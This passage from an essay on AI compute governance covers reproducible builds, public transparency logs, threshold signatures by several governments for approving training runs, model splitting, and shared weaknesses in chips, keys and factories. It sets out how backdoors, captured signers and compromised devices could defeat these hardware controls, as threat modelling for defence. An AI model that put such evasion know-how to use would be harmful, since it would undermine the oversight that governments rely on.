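With a reproducible build, each of the five governments can build the program on its own computers and sign only if its hash matches the company's. A backdoor in the company's build would change the hash, so the company would have to corrupt all five governments' builds to hide it. The chip's owner could do the same check, since Petrie and colleagues want the firmware to be open source. But a reproducible build requires everyone to use the same tools. If one of those tools secretly inserted a backdoor, all five governments would reproduce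 it and get matching hashes. They would therefore also have to check the tools, or build them from independent sources.

A public log addresses a different risk, that the company will sign an altered version and send it to one customer. The company adds the hash of every approved version to a list that anyone can read, and devices refuse any version that isn't on it. The company can still approve the altered version, but it can't do so in secret.

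The log also has to stop its operator from deleting entries later, so it hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash represents the whole list. To show that a version is among a million entries, the operator sends the 20 hashes that connect it to the top, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes long. Anyone who saved an earlier top hash can ask for proof that the new list contains all of the old one.

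A dishonest operator could still keep two lists, a clean one for the public and another for the target. Outside observers can prevent this by comparing the top hashes they see and signing each one. The target's device then accepts a list only if enough observers have signed its top hash, which is another threshold rule, such as three of five.

Gloria Z describes public logs as a way to prevent a one-off backdoored release aimed at a particular user, and says that Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already have private AI services in production. An iPhone sends a request to Apple's service, Private Cloud Compute, only if the server can attest that it is running software listed in Apple's public log. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so the log is one of the few limits on its control.

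Somebody also has to read the log. A hash doesn't reveal what a program does, and an attacker could disguise a backdoor as a routine update for all customers. To investigate a suspicious entry, outsiders need the program itself and preferably its source code. Even then, they may not find the backdoor until somebody has used it.

Logs would also make it harder for governments to approve updates secretly. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signature proves that a party approved an update, but proving that a party didn't approve one is much harder. That would require hardware-backed evidence from every device that held the party's key. If chips accepted only updates from a public log, a government accused of a secret approval could cite the log instead.

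### Training runs that several governments approve

Several researchers have suggested applying shared signatures to AI development. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, discuss dividing control over the "start switch" for large training runs, with digital votes and vetoes. They call the idea speculative and say it may be justified only in extreme scenarios. According to Ansari, policy researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that all parties cryptographically approve a large training run before it begins. FlexHEG's designers would let a defined set of governments approve training runs and operating licences, either unanimously or by majority.

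Under any of these proposals, a developer would describe a planned training run for the governments to examine. Those that agreed to it would sign a hash of the description, and the chips would not start without enough signatures. The governments would need to know a good deal about the run to decide sensibly, and some of those details would be commercial or military secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer might prove that a run stayed below a compute limit without disclosing the model's design. But a government couldn't judge from the amount of compute whether the model was safe.

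Choosing the members would be difficult. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the rules could require signatures from some key states or from a large majority of all participating states. A small group could decide quickly, but everyone else would have to trust it not to act in its own interest. For example, five governments with the leading AI companies might all be happy to reject a training run in a sixth country. A large majority is harder to control, though it is less diverse than it looks if allies vote together. Sastry and colleagues also warn that every party with a veto over technical advances could gain enormous power.

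In Petrie and Aarne's design, an update can also change the list of signers and the number of signatures required, so three captured signers out of five could remove the other two and keep control permanently. Petrie and Aarne would require more signatures for some kinds of update than for others, and changes to the list of signers should be among those that need the most. By the earlier figures, requiring four of five signatures for these changes would cut the chance of such a takeover from 0.9 to 0.05 per cent.

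A government might miss the deadline for answering a request because of an election, a war or a cyberattack. If silence counts as refusal, an attacker can block a request by cutting off enough signers, but if it counts as consent, the same attack can get a dangerous training run approved. Treating silence as refusal is safer for a new training run, since the usual harm is delay. For a licence that keeps a hospital's machines running, a missed deadline should probably lead to a short extension.

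Deadlock raises a similar problem when the rules expire. *International Security Applications* includes the option of extending the life of an update when the governments disagree. This keeps the chips running, but it lets a government that likes the current rules keep them in place by blocking every change. If the chips instead stop when the rules expire, a government that wants them to stop can get its way by blocking agreement. The governments would have to choose the default before they knew which of them it would favour, because during a dispute each would support the one that helped it.

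A member that lost a dispute could also leave the scheme. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to make its own chips could gradually exit by making them without the mechanism. Leaving might take years because chips already in use would still be subject to the old rules, but the countries best able to leave are also the ones whose participation matters most.

In April 2026 Ansari found no prototype of multi-government approval and rated the idea speculative, the lowest grade on his scale. The open questions he lists are key management, the choice of signatories, unresponsive signatories and the delay before training can start. Proposals to divide the power to disable chips in this way also lacked a detailed design. Counting signatures is easy, and Petrie and Aarne's program for it would fit on a page. It is harder to build a chip that its owner can't force to ignore the count,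 and to find a group of governments willing to take part.

The nearest working example has the more modest aim of letting parties with different interests share an AI model on agreed terms. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes an open-source demonstration that does this using protected areas of Intel processors. The institute imagines the United States leasing a model to an ally without the ally being able to copy the model or the United States being able to see the ally's data. It warns that the demonstration is too slow to deploy as it stands and needs protection against certain hardware attacks.

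Parties could instead share control by dividing the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes model splitting, in which each party holds a different part of the model's weights. If two governments each held half the weights, neither could run the model alone, even on chips that enforced no rules. The paper lists how to make this work as an open problem. A government might also train a replacement for the missing half, and splitting the model would not stop it from training a separate one.

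### When every signer relies on the same chip

The earlier calculation gave an attacker a 0.001 per cent chance of capturing all five signers. Suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw in the chip that lets its owner bypass the signature check. The total risk is then

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.00001 \approx 1\ \text{per cent},$$

about a thousand times as high. Going from five signers to fifty would make almost no difference, because the attacker doesn't need any of them.

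The signers' equipment can also share a weakness. *International Security Applications* mentions speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, was a method for generating random numbers, which computers use to make secret keys. If five governments made their keys with a generator that an attacker could predict, the attacker might work out all five keys. The signers should therefore use different equipment, preferably from different suppliers.

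A shared factory is harder to avoid, because few factories can make advanced chips. *International Security Applications* would have the rival blocs supervise it together, each with a representative on site. Some machines would need an international representative's permission to make any other design. A party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor, and inspectors would choose about one finished device in 1,000 for detailed examination.

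If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices past the other checks, this sampling would pick at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - 0.999^{1{,}000} \approx 63\ \text{per cent}.$$

The probability is only 3 per cent for 32 devices, about the number of accelerators that could reach the strict treaty threshold in a year. It is 0.1 per cent for a single device, which might be enough to steal a powerful model.

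The proposal therefore also includes distributing the devices at random, so that an attacker couldn't arrange to buy the compromised ones. If 1,000 devices in a million were compromised, a customer who bought 10,000 would get about ten of them on average. The attacker would still need to identify them, perhaps by a hidden signal in the chip.

Governments can also make the same mistake because they all relied on the same evidence. If a developer's chips under-report the compute used in a training run, five honest governments may unanimously approve the run. Separate signatures are more useful when each government has checked something different before signing. One might rely on its own power meters and another on interviews with the developer's staff. Baker and colleagues describe layers of verification that could supply this variety, and they also want several parties to approve any enforcement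 action. The governments would have to compare their findings before voting, including any that didn't fit the developer's account.
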